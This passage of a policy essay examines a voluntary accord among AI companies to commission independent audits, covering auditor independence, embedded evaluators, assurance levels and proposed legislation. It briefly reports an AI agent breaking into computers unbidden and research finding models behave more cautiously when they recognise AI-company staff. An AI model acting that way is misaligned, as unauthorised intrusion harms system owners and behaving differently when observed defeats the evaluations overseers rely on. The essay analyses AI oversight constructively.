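Speed is a good argument for starting this way. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete and that agreement on legislation had been hard to reach. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, which they can do much faster than Congress can amend a statute. A joint promise also reduces the disadvantage a company faces if it spends time and money on audits while its rivals do not.

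Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally favours light regulation.

Trump relied on reputation and rivalry. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he said the companies themselves were at stake if something went wrong and that they would be "policing each other". Rivals have the expertise and a reason to expose each other's failures, but Google cannot see whether Meta's auditor received the records it asked for. All six companies also benefit if the public believes self-regulation works, which gives them a reason to keep quiet about one another's failures.

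Trump also argued that the models are so complex that it is "very hard" for an outsider to examine them. If this is true, it is also a reason to doubt the accord's third layer.

The accord may already have had some effect. In November OpenAI cited it when announcing the first outside evaluators to work inside the company. But more than two weeks before the signing, Sam Altman had promised to admit such evaluators, so OpenAI might have admitted them anyway.

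### The case against

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects the idea that promises can reduce the harm to Americans. In a comment to NPR that Duball quotes, he said the only way to do that is through "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers. He reasons that companies gain from moving fast while the public bears much of the harm from accidents, so a company may still benefit from an unsafe decision.

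The accord's inner layers also depend on managers listening to their staff. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about the security of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face. An internal safety team helps little if managers can ignore its warnings too. The accord tells companies to "empower" the team but does not specify how.

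Courts may provide some of the pressure that the accord lacks. A class action against OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face attack relies partly on a state law against computer intrusion. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its share sale that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But lawsuits usually come after someone has been harmed, and it is unclear how existing law applies to an AI agent that breaks into a computer without being told to.

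Any of the six companies covered by California's SB 53 could also make the promise of an outside audit enforceable by writing it into its published safety framework.

### Auditors who want rules for auditors

The accord uses the word "independent" in both the third and fourth layers without defining it. This is Avani Desai's main complaint (2026, *Schellman CEO*). Desai welcomes the accord but objects that it does not establish who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore fulfil the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

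She gives the example of an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope, runs some tests and writes a favourable report. If the evaluator also helped design the safeguards, readers should doubt its objectivity. Customers might also mistake a limited finding for a general endorsement if the major risks were outside the scope, a mistake that HireVue's publicity invited in 2021.

Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on the quality of assessors' work. She thinks reports should state what the assessor examined and left out. She also wants standards that smaller developers can afford to meet.

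Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from such rules. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN makes a similar case, and is equally open about the motive, in his Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He argues that a credible market protects both the public and auditors who do the work properly, who would otherwise be "undercut by those who don't".

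Desai and Sullivan have an interest in the question, but problems of the kind they describe do exist. X could replace an auditor that criticised it, and some employers in New York treated one of their own departments as independent. Their interest matters more to the choice of remedy. If a regulator copied its qualifications for auditors from accounting or cybersecurity certification, firms like Schellman would probably qualify at once. Research groups such as METR and Apollo might not, though they have produced some of the most informative findings about frontier models. Desai herself writes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

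### How much assurance, and from whom

Several groups have tried to supply the missing definitions. The most ambitious attempt is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and his colleagues published in January 2026. They want auditors to verify a company's safety and security claims and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. They also want auditors to have deep but secure access to information the company does not publish.

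The paper's main innovation is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for rating how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the fourth, verification is continuous and should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

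A scale of this kind would make it harder for a company to pass off a small audit as a large one if it had to print "level 1" next to the words "independently audited". On their own, those words could describe six weeks of reading documents or a permanent team with access to every training run.

To protect auditors from pressure, Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also want to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the company they audit. One way would be a central pool like Gujarat's.

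AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is more modest. The forum is a group of organisations that test AI models, and its standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, covering independence, access and transparency. Shared conditions help small evaluators negotiate, because they can refuse a bad contract by pointing to a rule that their competitors also follow. This works only if the competitors refuse too, because a company that can find one willing evaluator outside the group does not have to accept the standard.

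A protocol from September 2026 grades independence in three respects: control, shared AI components and evidence. Control is a familiar concern from accounting, but shared AI components are a newer problem. Evaluators increasingly use AI models to read transcripts and mark answers, so two evaluators with no financial ties may still rely on the same model.

Suppose that two evaluators each use a marking model that misses 10% of dangerous answers. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, only about 1% of dangerous answers will get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If the evaluators use the same model in the same way, both will miss the same 10%, and the second evaluation will add almost nothing. The risk is greater still if the marking model comes from the company under review, since it may share blind spots with the model it is marking.

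Similarly, three evaluators who all work from the same files, selected by the company, have not confirmed one another's findings. Random selection, which the pymetrics audit partly relied on, reduces this problem.

Under Apollo Research's principles for embedded evaluations, evaluators need enough resources for the work as well as access, and the company has to give weight to their findings. The last condition is difficult to write into a contract because nobody can oblige a manager to take a report seriously, but a company can promise to answer in writing. The EU's Digital Services Act gives platforms one month to do so.

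### An evaluator at the next desk

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different arrangement on 12 September, before the accord. He wanted the industry to slow down, and suggested placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to verify that it did. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to the company's own risk teams and the right to publish. The company could remove information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not a finding because it was unfavourable.

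In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko asked several experts about the plan. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, called it "extremely naive". He argued that auditors need access to people above all, and that a million documents can be as useless as none.

But Chiodo said that auditors who have a desk and a badge and go for drinks with the staff on Fridays then find it difficult to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". There is some evidence for this outside AI, since factory inspectors were more lenient at sites they had visited before.

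Answering one objection makes the other worse, because an auditor who never meets the company's staff avoids capture but learns less. American accounting rules compromise by changing the individual auditors while the firm stays the same. An evaluation group could similarly send new evaluators every few months while keeping its records and contacts, though this would be expensive for an organisation with only a handful of specialists.

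Chiodo and Edwards also distrust the right to redact. Edwards expects redaction decisions to be "political and commercial". METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic partly supports them, although its main conclusions were still useful.

Models may also behave differently for auditors. In August, researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks but told them they were talking to different kinds of people. When told they were talking to employees of an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically. The effects were small on average, but older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, which newer models no longer do.

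An embedded evaluator who uses an employee's account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public gets. Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it has no cues that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling past conversations does not help evaluators anticipate new dangers. An audit could combine the two methods, but it would need access to real users' conversations, which raises privacy problems.

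Finding enough auditors may be just as hard. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can check the work done in that role. By that standard, neither METR's small team at Anthropic nor Apollo's at OpenAI could have audited a whole company. A small team can still answer a precise question well.

### Turning promises into law

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a license. The government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not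 precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Licensing would give a regulator something to take away from an auditor that approves everything, as accreditation does in the audit systems that Raji and colleagues compared. But the field is young, few organisations can do the work, and officials might license the wrong ones. A provisional register could be a compromise. It would be open to any evaluator that discloses its funding and methods, and a public body could remove those that file false reports.

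To meet the court test, the government would need detailed evidence from inside the company that a risk is imminent, and an auditor would be the obvious source. If the company controlled what the auditor could see or pass on, the government could have the power to stop a model but lack the evidence to use that power.

In November, the second part of Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* outlined tougher legislation for frontier companies. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

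Under the accord, a company can train and release several models while its auditor is still working. With a 60-day waiting period, evaluators could report before the company took its next step, but the wait alone would not oblige the company to change its plans if the report was bad. Under Amodei's plan, the government would have the power to stop training.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The worry is reasonable in general, because large companies can afford compliance staff that small rivals cannot. It is less of a concern when rules apply only to frontier companies, since nearly all of those are already large. Anthropic would also have to obey the rules, and the power to block training could seriously hurt its business.

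Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, wants to give the government a larger role in the testing itself. Its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) proposes combining internal evaluation, assessment by "qualified third parties" and government testing, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. Government testing before release would be mandatory for the most advanced models. The document also calls for a debate about whether to put the most dangerous AI capabilities off limits.

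Public testers would not depend on the company for fees or, if they had a legal mandate, for access. Governments also hold classified information about weapons that private evaluators usually cannot see. But an independent public body can still do superficial work, as New York City's reviews of hiring audits showed. Testing before release would also have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which involved unreleased models.

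### Testing the accord against one design

*Frontier AI Auditing* is a useful comparison for the accord because its proposals cover access, standards and independence together. The table applies its main requirements.

| What the design requires | What the accord provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An outside auditor | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" | Met, if the auditor really is independent |
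| Checks on the company's claims about safety and security | An assessment of whether controls are "operating as intended" | Partly met |
| Comparison with relevant standards | Standards that the companies will write themselves | Undecided |
| Deep access to non-public information | No stated right of access | Undecided |
| Safeguards against conflicts of interest | The word "independent", without a definition | Undecided |
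| A stated level of assurance | None | Not met |
| Coverage of misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI | Explicit mention of cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended access to systems | Partly met |

The undecided requirements matter most, because each company will settle them privately in its contract with the auditor. Suppose a company hires a consultancy for six weeks and shows it the written procedures for a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. The consultancy interviews two managers and reports that the filter works as intended. The company has hired an auditor, received an assessment and kept its promise. But by the standard of Brundage and colleagues, the consultancy has had far too little access to support a general claim about the company's safety.

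Another company could give its auditor training records, unreleased models and free access to staff, and let the auditor publish whatever it found. Both companies would have complied equally with the accord. OpenAI's embedded assessments could also count as compliance, even if Apollo is right that OpenAI offered it only part of one model's training to examine.

Each company could fill most of these gaps without a new law by publishing its auditor's contract, including the fee, scope, right of access and rules on redaction, with trade secrets removed. Readers would then know in January whether the auditor could examine the company's safeguards or only read about them. Christo Wilson's team published its contract this way for its audit of pymetrics in 2020.
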